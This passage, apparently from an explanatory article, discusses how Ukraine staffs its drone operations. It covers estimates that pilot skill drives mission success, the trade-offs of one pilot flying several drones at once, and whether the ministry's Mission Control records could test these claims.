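Matlack and Gill, who interviewed people involved in drone training in Ukraine in 2025, call the staffing of unmanned systems "chronically under-researched". Their interviewees commonly estimated that the pilot's skill accounts for up to 80% of a mission's success. Nobody appears to have measured this, and it is hard to say what a percentage of success would mean. If the estimate is even roughly right, group control could let the best pilots handle the final minutes of many more attacks, but it could also let one exhausted pilot spoil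 five missions instead of one.

Sine's founders don't expect to need fewer people soon. In a Cybernews interview that the French aerospace network NAE reposted, they said they were close to making swarms work on the battlefield, "but we need operators, and a lot of them".

The ministry may already have the records to check some of these claims. In January 2026 it launched Mission Control, which tracks drone missions in real time inside Ukraine's battle-management software, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Launches “Mission Control” System to Centralize Military Drone Operations*. If those records include who flew each drone, they could show whether pilots with five bombers lose more of them than pilots with one.
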